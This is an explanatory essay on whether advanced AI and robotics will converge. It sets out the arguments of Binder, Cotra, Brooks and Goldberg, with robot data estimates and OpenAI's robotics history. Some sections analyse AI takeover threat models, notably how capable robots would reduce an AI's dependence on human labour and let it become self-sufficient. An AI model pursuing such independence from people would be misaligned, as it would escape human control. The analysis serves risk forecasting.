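# Will advanced AI and robotics converge, and what would a gap between them mean for the risk of AI takeover?

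## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence and robotics are separate fields that overlap. A chatbot has no body, and most factory robots repeat a programmed routine with little or no AI. In recent years AI has advanced much faster than robotics. By late 2026 general models (large AI models that developers train on text, code and images for many uses) could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades. Most robots still could not do household chores. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran the 100 metres in less time than Usain Bolt's world record. Yet Fung (2026) pointed out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot system could reliably handle a household's laundry from the basket to the ironing board.

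Robots' success rates at chores depend heavily on the test. Stanford's AI Index found that robots failed at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Ticong (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Five months later, the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure's trials covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, which its robots had practised elsewhere, so the difference between the two results does not measure five months of progress.

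Some researchers fear that AI systems could one day take control of the world's main decisions away from people. An AI that can act only through computers depends on people for everything physical, from mining copper to replacing a failed power supply in a data centre. Capable robots would weaken that dependence, so it may matter a good deal for AI safety whether they arrive together with very capable AI or many years after it.

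Forecasts of general-purpose robots have a poor record. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collected published predictions. In 1983, for example, a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister said every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. The researchers still think general-purpose robots are now coming, partly because general models have begun to control robots without having been designed to.

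### Two meanings of convergence

Convergence in technology means the same models come to be used both to do computer work and to control robots. Convergence in time means machines reach comparable ability at computer work and physical work at about the same time.

The technologies are already well on the way to converging. For some years the leading robotics companies have used specialised models trained on robot or human-movement data to output robot actions. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes how many VLAs already start from a general vision-language model, so the two fields build on the same kind of model. In the autumn of 2026 experimenters also connected general models directly to robots. The Hindustan Times reports that Astra, an OpenAI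 model not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge using a robotic arm and video from the robot's point of view.

Convergence in technology does not guarantee convergence in time. If a developer released a general model tomorrow that could run any robot body with the skill of a trained person, convergence in technology would be complete. The developer could copy the model onto thousands of computers within days, and every copy could start on computer work at once, but physical work would have to wait for bodies. If the world had, say, 100,000 suitable bodies, and each worked at human speed for 20 hours a day, the fleet would do the daily work of 250,000 people working eight hours each. Rivière and Denain estimate that today's robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and at those speeds the fleet would match only about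 25,000 to 83,000 workers. Factories would have to build any further bodies, which would take motors, gears, batteries and, for now, human staff. AI could therefore stay far ahead of robotics for years, even with a single model serving both.

Conversely, specialised robot models could reach human skill at about the same time as general models reach it in office work, while the two remain separate products from separate companies.

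### The parts of a robot system

A robot is a machine that senses itself or its surroundings and produces physical effects on the world. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* lists the main components: actuators, such as motors and grippers, which create movement; sensors; a control system that determines how the robot responds to sensor readings; structural material; a power source; and computing fast enough to react in time, for instance to stop an arm when a person steps close.

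The question of convergence requires dividing the control system again, into slow planning and fast low-level control. If a robot is told to put a dirty mug in the dishwasher, planning covers the steps a person could describe in words: find the mug, notice that the dishwasher door is shut, open it, and choose a free place in the rack. This planning can take several seconds without harm. Low-level control turns each step into commands to the joints and has to correct them many times a second as the mug slips or the robot's weight shifts. A robot with an excellent planner can still drop the mug if its low-level control is poor.

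Robotics researchers often borrow two labels from psychology, "system two" for slow deliberation and "system one" for fast reaction. General models have so far been stronger at deliberation. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined GPT-6 Astra's results on 42 simulated tasks and found that the model excelled at tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with tasks that needed precise movement.

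When a general model runs a robot, software called a harness passes camera images to the model and turns the model's replies into robot commands. How much of the work the harness and other software do varies between experiments, and this affects what a result shows. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot on its feet. A good score on that test is therefore evidence about planning and using arms and hands, but not about balance. The AI developer Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the general models of the time could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, a controller that had already learned the basic movements.

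A robot's body also limits what AI can do with it. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that in a test named Robots' Last Exam, one general model completed five of 16 simulated workflows with free-floating grippers, but none of the nine models completed any when they had to work through a robot's actual arms and joints. Skills also don't transfer easily from one body to another. A humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to keep its balance during a reach that a fixed arm can make without any risk of falling. Fung contrasts physical skills with apps for this reason. An app installs on any phone, but a robot that receives another robot's knowledge of shirts still has to work out how to fold one with its own hands.

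Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, helps distinguish the limits of the robot's body from those of its software. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), it is fairly clear that human operators were steering them. If so, the hardware was good enough for bar work, but the software was not. Videos of robots can be misleading because viewers often cannot tell who or what is in control.

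### Fixed industrial robots and general-purpose robots

The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year, according to Market Business News. Nearly all of them differ from the robots in the convergence debate. A typical industrial arm welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers program it for that weld and arrange the factory so that each frame arrives in the same position.

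*Robots That Rove*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1984), explains when specialized robots make economic sense. A fixed arm on an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions all day, so a special gripper and a narrow program beat a more expensive general method. A robot that moves around meets surprises, and special grippers stop being economical when it must handle many unexpected objects. The same reasoning still holds. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes a purpose-built machine from the French company Gobano Robotics that folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. The company claims a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's throughput. That performance is useful in a laundry, but it is little evidence that the machine could fold a shirt.

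A general-purpose robot would do varied physical work in places that nobody had arranged for it. Three abilities are worth keeping apart:

- Navigation is moving from place to place. Robots already do this commercially: they deliver food in several cities and carry goods around warehouses.
- Manipulation is grasping, moving and changing objects. Most physical labour consists of it. Outside simple tasks in controlled settings it remained mostly in the laboratory when Rivière and Denain surveyed the field in February 2026.
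- Transfer is coping with new objects, rooms and tasks without extensive retraining. Rivière and Denain regard it as the main bottleneck, and advise readers not to assume it unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

Reliability comes on top of all three. Making a robot do a task once is much easier than making one do it hundreds of times a day for years, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper cites the research firm Counterpoint's finding that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

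"Humanoid" describes a robot's shape, not whether it is general-purpose. A humanoid that can only perform a rehearsed dance is as narrow as a welding arm, while a wheeled base with two good arms might do most of the work in a warehouse. The one practical advantage of the human shape is that people have built homes, stairs and tools to fit it.

### Moravec's paradox

Robotics lagged behind AI long before language models. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but a machine that could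 find and move the pieces was complex and unreliable. Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". This observation, which he had also made in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec used evolution to explain why perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain have become very efficient at both. People overlook these abilities because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly, so it is easier for a machine to outperform them. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less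 capable at perception and movement.

He expected growing computer power to close the gap and published a timetable. Robots able to handle most objects would appear between 2000 and 2010, and robots that rehearse tasks in simulation would follow in the 2020s. In the 2030s, engineers would combine such robots with reasoning programs, superhuman by then, to make machines with most human abilities. He was forecasting convergence in both senses. The simulations and reasoning programs have come roughly when he expected, but the robots that can handle most objects have not.

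Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot models, offers a different explanation in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), attributing the paradox largely to scarce data. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text already on the web. Nobody writes down how to move an arm when scrubbing a greasy pan, because people already know how and find it hard to put into words. According to Stanford University, developers trained Meta's Llama model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets hold about a million episodes, each a record of one attempt at a task. The robot datasets are clearly much smaller, though the two counts can't be compared directly because an episode contains far more data than a token.

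The company also compared its own model, which had already learned from a large body of robot data, with a standard vision-language model that had not. Both got extra training on everyday tasks such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, and for most tasks the company collected less than nine hours of new data. Its own model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while the standard model never succeeded. This supports the view that robot data matters, though the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and general models have improved a great deal since. The result is also compatible with Moravec's argument, because evolution may well be why people perform these skills unconsciously, and therefore why text describing them is missing.

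The two accounts lead to different expectations. If physical skill is the harder problem, robots should keep trailing until machines have much more computing power or better methods. If the obstacle is a shortage of data, the lag should last only as long as the shortage, and companies can pay to end it. Cost may also explain part of the lag. In the online discussion *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, one participant noted that anyone can do real software development on a $2,000 laptop, whereas experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at perhaps $100,000.

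The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is a real law. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it reflects which problems researchers find interesting. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the remaining tasks seem to form a pattern. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that would be hard for machines until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan concludes that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time. Given this history, the paradox describes a long-standing gap well but is a weak basis for predicting how long the gap will last.

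### AGI, takeover and extinction

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) include physical work. Under those definitions, AGI could not arrive before capable robots, so the definition alone would remove the question of a gap. It is therefore better to define AGI as an AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, such as programming, research, design and management. AGI could then exist in a world with very few useful robots.

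A takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world's main decisions against human wishes. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid for a week is a disaster but not a takeover, because the control does not last. A government that lets an AI set its budget, and can withdraw the permission, has delegated a decision, which is not a takeover either. Accidents also do not count. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that one small general model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations designed to expose failures. The models they tested often failed to understand their surroundings, which is dangerous in a home but unrelated to seizing power.

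People often confuse two other outcomes with AI takeover. One is a seizure of power by a small group of people, such as officials or company executives, using AI systems that obey them. Everyone else might lose as much as in an AI takeover, but humans would still make the decisions. Robots matter in this case because a ruler with machines for soldiers and workers depends less on other people's consent.

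AI takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other. AI systems could hold power over a living population indefinitely, and might have good reason to keep people alive if they needed human labour. A person could also use AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, without any AI having taken power. To outlast humanity, an AI would need to be self-sufficient, with enough machines to maintain and expand itself without human labour. In 1991, Moravec imagined that condition for the years after 2050, with machines running the companies and doing the research and the productive work. He thought that they would move their industry into space and leave the earth to people.

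## The view that general AI will soon be able to run robots

Some researchers expect capable robots to follow soon after AI that can do most office work. They accept that robots are still poor at most physical jobs, but they blame the control software more than the hardware. If they are right, better general AI will solve most of the problem.

The physicist Damon Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed case for this view. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation group METR, holds a similar view. So do Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Eric Jang, who led AI work at the humanoid maker 1X. Both men have overseen robot development.

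### The remote-operation argument

The argument starts from machines that people already control remotely. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures with uncrewed submersibles and performed surgery remotely. Remote control was worth the trouble only where a person could not be present, but it shows that machines can do skilled physical work when they are controlled skillfully.

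Household robots also provide some evidence. In a Wall Street Journal test, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset got 1X's NEO humanoid to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Teleoperation is clumsy, so a robot's body may be capable of more than its operator can make it do. Binder concedes that such demonstrations show only light work, without digging or power tools.

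The next step in the argument is that operating a machine remotely is itself remote work, so an AI that can do every remote job should be able to do this one. Binder argues that jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. A person with those abilities can operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. An AI should do at least as well, and developers could then copy what it had learned.

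Part of this argument is true by definition. If "all remote work" includes steering a robot from another room, then an AI that can't do this isn't yet AGI, and the argument gives no reason to expect AI to run robots soon. If the phrase covers only work such as programming, design and management, Binder must also assume that these skills carry over to controlling robots. He accepts that an AI could in principle master office work without being able to control robots, but he doubts that AI will develop that way.

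The evidence on that premise is mixed. In the summer of 2026, general models were already producing original mathematical proofs, but the best of them succeeded in only 5.5% of one set of robot-arm tasks. Great skill at some remote work therefore does not guarantee skill at controlling robots. In September, OpenAI released Astra, another general model, which controlled robot arms far better, as one would expect if robot control improves with general progress.

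Large models can also be too slow, taking several seconds to choose a movement. Binder expects robots to combine a large model for judgement with a small, fast one for movement, as several companies' systems already do. He also thinks dexterity suits brute-force training, because a grasp or fine adjustment lasts only a second or two and a fleet of arms or a simulator can practise it an enormous number of times. Using two models makes the claim about general AI more modest, because the general model would not run the robot alone. Someone would still have to train the small model, though an AGI might do that itself.

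Cotra reaches a similar conclusion in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. She leans towards the view that "brains" more than bodies have held back both humanoid robots, which are not yet useful, and self-driving cars, which were slow to arrive. She also draws on the history of office automation, in which engineers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess with special-purpose programs. Models with very broad training then learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same course, with general-purpose robotics taking over the many tasks that nobody would automate one by one.

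Lee replies that hands, durability and repair costs are serious limits in their own right. Cotra treats this as an open question. She would like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving, and says she would push back her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics stalled completely over the next couple of years.

Jang argued in 2024 that AI software and robot software were becoming the same engineering problem. Unlike a program in a closed software environment, an agent that deals with customers or orders a taxi can't rely on its commands working as expected. It has to judge how confident it should be and learn from its own experience, as a robot does. Jang concluded that AGI without a body and AGI in a robot should arrive at roughly the same time.

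Semafor reports that Hassabis thinks text-to-video models could be key to both general-purpose robotics and AGI, because an AGI will have to understand the physical world. According to Stellar Moments, he also believes that a breakthrough in physical intelligence is about 18 months away. However, to catch a wet glass, a robot needs more than the ability to predict on video how the glass will slip.

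People who share the general view disagree about how to build the controller. Google DeepMind still develops a separate family of robot models. Parada (2026) introduced the latest of them in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. She wrote that robots of every shape need AI models that let them think, but acknowledged the problem of transferring skills between bodies. That problem could make an AI's skills harder to copy across machines than Binder's argument suggests.

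### AI as a tool for building robot software

General AI models could also speed up robotics without controlling any robots, even if they fall short of AGI. Robots can practice easily in simulation, but for many manipulation tasks the simulations don't match real physics closely enough for the practice to carry over. Making them both accurate and fast is largely a programming and physics problem, and general models are strong in both subjects. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Understanding Robots) predicts that roboticists will use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, whether or not models of its kind ever control robots directly.

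Cotra makes a more ambitious prediction in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI systems to take over most AI research within a few years and to produce successors that learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than developers need today. Those skills would include operating robots, making semiconductors and mining. The remaining work would mainly be deploying the AI and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. If robotics has lagged mainly for lack of data, such systems would remove that obstacle. But Cotra presents this as a best guess about future systems, not as a finding from robotics experiments.

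Cotra also separates what an AI could do from what people let it do. An AI might be able to run power stations through robots while humans continue to build and maintain them. If all the people then died, the AI might struggle to build the robots it needed in time. In an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate their own production.

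### How much physical work needs a body

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder also tries to estimate how much of industry's work requires hands. The series is about an economy devoted to building more of itself, which would need miners, machinists and construction crews, or machines to do their work, but hardly any waiters or lawyers.

To find out what it would consist of, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An entry might show how much electricity an aluminium smelter uses, for example. He adds the equipment that each industry needs, replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, and assumes that all output goes into further growth. The outputs then have to satisfy this equation:

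*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's output and *g* is the growth rate. For each unit of an industry's output, *A* gives the materials and services used up, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *K* the stock of equipment required. At the fastest steady growth rate, output doubles roughly once a year, even with the production methods of 2017. The solution also gives the mix of industries, with construction rising from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

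Binder then works out which occupations this economy would include and divides them into tasks using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. He weights each task by the number of people who do it and sorts the tasks by what a machine would need in order to do them.

| Kind of task | Share of the work | How Binder expects an AGI to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary without human workers, or possible remotely | about 53% | Software does the paperwork, data collection and coordination |
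| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine feed an AI that replaces the driver |
| Perception, such as reading an instrument or checking a part | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone or four-legged robot that carries them |
| Manual work | 33% | Robot arms, mobile robots and machines that nobody has built yet |

Factory jobs make up half of the manual work (about 16% of all the work), outdoor jobs 32% (about 11%), and maintenance and repair 18% (about 6%).

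Binder considers factories the easiest place for an AGI to run robots. Robot arms are already stronger and more precise than human ones, but planning an arm's motions in advance can cost several times as much as the arm. An AGI could plan the motions itself and step in when something unusual happened, so a routine that worked 99.9% of the time would be good enough. Simple grippers could do much of the sorting and packing, and wheeled robots could carry parts between stations.

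Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and other machines, are an exception. Cables have no fixed shape and almost every harness is different. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires, but no machine lays out a whole harness.

For construction, Binder imagines small demolition robots with interchangeable tools, and lifting platforms with arms in place of the workers' basket. Few such machines exist. He says this is because nobody had a reason to build them without a controller capable enough to run them. That is plausible, but this part of the estimate still relies on untested hardware. Binder says a rigorous study would grade every construction task by difficulty, and that he has not done one.

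Repair is even harder, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. A technician may have to reach behind a panel and loosen a connector by feel. Binder suggests having robots replace whole modules and repair them on a bench, and having engineers design new equipment that machines can service. This would help little with existing power stations and chip factories. He guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few percent of the work.

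AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* dismisses some of the hardest tasks as unimportant because they are infrequent and lie outside the regular flow of production. It puts far more weight on automating the design and construction of production machines. Yet how often a task occurs is a poor measure of how much depends on it. A bearing may need replacing once in five years, but the production line stops until someone replaces it. Binder's percentages have the same weakness because they are based on counts of workers. Short task descriptions can also hide manual work. For example, "inspect equipment" sounds like a job for a camera, but it can require removing a cover.

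He replies that leaving a few tasks to people would do little to limit growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If robots failed at manual work in general, leaving a third of all tasks to people, production could only triple. And an economy that needs people for even one task in 20 stops if they all stop working, so an AI would have to automate those remaining tasks too before it could survive without humans.

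The estimate also assumes AGI. In August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, Binder wrote that AI systems were not close to it. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The breakdown makes it plausible that most industrial work does not require human-like hands, but it can't show when an AI will be able to do the third that is manual.

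### OpenAI's robotics teams

OpenAI has twice closed a separate robotics team, for different reasons. Its early team became known for a five-fingered robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. The hand's controller had learned from 13,000 years of accumulated practice, and the best version solved the cube in roughly 20% to 60% of attempts, depending on the test. OpenAI stopped the work in October 2020. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021), co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company made huge progress wherever it had plenty of data, which robotics lacked. He added that a robotics company would probably have continued, but OpenAI's goal was AGI.

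Sam Altman, the chief executive, later told Bill Gates that OpenAI had started on robots too early, and that bad simulators and breaking tendons had distracted it from other work (O'Brien, 2024). The company came to believe that it needed "intelligence and cognition" first and could adapt them to physical tasks afterwards. Binder and Cotra expect the same order of events.

OpenAI began rebuilding its robotics team in the spring of 2024. At first it planned to supply models to robot makers rather than compete with them, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024). OpenAI's startup fund had invested in Figure, 1X and Physical Intelligence, and the company worked with Figure on AI for humanoids until Figure ended the partnership in February 2025. By then OpenAI wanted its own hardware. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* describes OpenAI job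 advertisements for engineers to work on sensors, motors and gearboxes.

OpenAI also set out to collect the data it had lacked in 2020. 凤凰网's *OpenAI撤销独立机器人团队，将机器人研究并入通用模型体系以加快研发* (2026) reports that about 100 people worked in three shifts at a data-collection laboratory in San Francisco, and that the company was planning a second. In September 2026, OpenAI was still offering some robotics recruits base salaries of up to $500,000.

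Two months later OpenAI dissolved its robotics team, as Shao (2026) first reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*. The robotics researchers joined the main research team, while the hardware and applied robotics staff moved to the division that develops products. OpenAI described the change as a way to speed up robotics. At the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on Sora, a model that generates video and therefore has to represent how objects move. The company said they changed their minds when general models such as Astra turned out to be directly applicable to robots.

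Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem", but as one more use of general intelligence, like legal or financial work. But Shi still sees a use for specialised models. According to Infobae, he noted that large models are slow and run on distant servers, while small models on board a robot can work without a connection.

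Two founders of robotics companies were also cautious. Russ Tedrake of Walden Robotics said that companies like his learn from robots working in factories, experience that AI laboratories can't easily match. Pete Florence of Generalist said it was unclear whether any current model would dominate robotics in the long run. Both have a commercial interest in specialised models surviving, just as OpenAI has one in its general models succeeding.

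Money may also explain the decision. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to give up "side quests", and Sora, the model OpenAI's roboticists had planned to build on, was among the projects the company dropped to free computing resources. OpenAI may therefore have merged the teams because it could no longer afford a separate one, whether or not general models were the better route.

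The company is still developing a humanoid, which Altman hopes to show in public in 2027. It was encouraged by results from an Nvidia simulation, in which Astra beat the best specialised model on the leaderboard. But unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that each completed task cost about $36 in the most successful set-up, and that a cheaper set-up took more than 18 seconds to choose each action.

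## The view that robots will lag behind for many years

Other people who know robotics well think general-purpose robots are possible but expect them to lag behind AI for many years. They think control software is only one of several obstacles, and that better AI will do less to remove the others.

Three people who hold this view have argued for it in detail. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated the question with Cotra, has long reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Rodney Brooks led a robotics group at MIT, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, has studied how robots pick things up for about 40 years. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, so both would gain if customers chose more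 specialized machines over humanoids.

Some roboticists are just as cautious. In 2025 one told the newsletter ChinaTalk that solving the general robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to any real effect on the world, though that figure is an impression and predates Astra. When ChinaTalk's staff attended the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026, they found better hardware and higher benchmark scores but still thought general-purpose robots were a long way off. Speakers and students there also joked darkly that Astra would put them out of work.

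### Touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla were then planning to teach their robots manual skills from video of people at work. Video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object has started to slip. People sense both through about 17,000 touch receptors in the skin of each hand, including around 1,000 in each fingertip.

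Brooks illustrates the point with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She fails several times to grasp a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also draws on the history of machine learning. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded by learning from enormous amounts of data, but in each case engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech, and speech recognition builds on that work. But there is no established way to record, store or play back touch, so he expects that more video will not produce dexterity.

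One reply is that other sensors could do the job of skin. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's conversation, noted that self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the weaknesses of cameras, and that a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. When a reader put a similar point to Brooks, he answered that he had nothing against such solutions and was criticising only attempts to rely on ordinary cameras. His claim is therefore much narrower than his title, because he is objecting to one way of training robots, which companies can change.

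Some hardware makers are already adding touch sensors to robot hands. According to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*, a hand made by Sharpa has more than 1,000 tactile sensors per fingertip, close to the human number. Researchers have also started to collect recordings of skilled touch, which sensors alone do not provide. Brooks describes an MIT device in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand fixed beside it, while sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record each contact.

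Another reply is that some people manage with little or no feeling in their hands. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles. Another reader told Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that nobody without touch could reach into the inner pocket of a bag and find the right object by feel. Hook prostheses are perhaps a better example, since a hook has no skin but experienced users do skilled manual work with one. The tension they feel in the cable that opens the hook helps them.

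These cases suggest that a good brain can compensate for much of the missing sensation, though it will work more slowly. That slowness may be tolerable, since a robot working around the clock at a quarter of human speed would do about as much in a week as a person working 40 hours. Brooks doubts that robots trained in the current way will learn the tasks at all, and says speed is not his point.

Operators who feel little or nothing through their controls have folded laundry with robots, which seems to count against Brooks's view. But Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson on why laundry is easy. Folding a towel tolerates errors of one to three centimetres, takes little force from the wrist, and needs only fingers that open and close. Success with towels is therefore weak evidence that robots can loosen a connector behind a panel, a task Binder also considers hard. The two sides disagree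 mainly about how much of the world's work resembles that task.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that very capable AI would speed up the design of better robot hands less than people expect. An AI could propose a new material for artificial skin or a layout for the sensors, but somebody would still have to make the skin and test whether it survived a month of hard use. A commenter replied with the remote-operation argument. That argument covers any job that existing hands can do, but other jobs would have to wait for the experiments.

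### The shortage of robot data

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist for training language models, and notes that robotics has no comparable stock. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) tries to measure the difference by converting both kinds of data into time.

He explains the arithmetic in A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast interview. A person would need about 1.2 billion hours to read the text behind Qwen, a large vision-language model. Physical Intelligence had collected about 10,000 hours of robot data by teleoperation. Hence:

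1,200,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000 hours = 120,000

Goldberg compares 10,000 hours of robot data, roughly a year, with 120,000 years of reading, and rounds the gap to 100,000 years. A simple calculation gives a similar figure for the text. Llama's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, at the usual three-quarters of a word per token, and someone reading 200 words a minute without stopping would finish them in about 107,000 years. Counting tokens also gives a similar ratio. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that a leading open collection of robot data has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text used for large language models.

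Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. At a rate of one year of data per year, the field would need 100,000 years to catch up. Goldberg does not believe it will take that long, and told A3 that the calculation was "somewhat naive".

This view depends on doubtful assumptions, including that an hour of reading teaches a model as much as an hour of robot work, and that robots need as much data as language models do. Goldberg suspects that robots need more, because a language model only has to choose the next word, while a humanoid with two dexterous hands has more than 50 joint movements to control. A robot model that starts from a general model might need less robot data, though, because it already has information about what mugs are and where people keep them.

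The assumption of a constant rate has already proved wrong. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists leading robot models trained on 10,000 to 20,000 hours of data each. One Chinese company told ChinaTalk that it had gathered more than a million hours within a year of its founding, largely by paying people to do housework with hand-held grippers. By September 2026, Goldberg himself put the total at 10 to 100 years of data (Scallan 2026, *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*). On his measure, that cuts the gap from a factor of 100,000 to between 1,000 and 10,000.

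The most carefully worked reply is It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, from a robotics newsletter. Its target is two trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 2. It assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second, so that one robot running without a break would need about 6,300 years. Allowing for idle time and useless data raises this to roughly 70,000 robot-years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would divide the time by 1,000. The calculation then assumes that each year of robot data can be stretched tenfold with simulation, and tenfold again with video of people:

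70,000 years ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

By the newsletter's guess, such a project would cost about a billion dollars, which a large company could afford. The weakest step in its time estimate is multiplying the two tenfold gains, since the robot may learn much the same things from simulation and video. The project would take seven years if only one of them helped, and 70 years if neither did. A bigger fleet would shorten all these times, provided the robots encountered enough different situations.

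Goldberg doubts both shortcuts. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but less well for grasping, which depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* describes a more encouraging result for simulation. A team at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model in more than 94,000 simulated environments, and the model then controlled a real arm well enough to put an apple on a plate. The team did not try it on cloth or on fitting parts together.

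Goldberg's solution is to build robots that do one job well enough to sell, using conventional engineering alongside machine learning, and to collect data while they work. Machines from his company, Ambi, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He would then move to related tasks, and eventually from warehouses to factories, hospitals and homes. This route is slow because each step has to fund the next. The size of the gap also depends on which data one counts. Goldberg's comparison uses one year of teleoperation data, although Ambi had 22 years of data from sorting packages.

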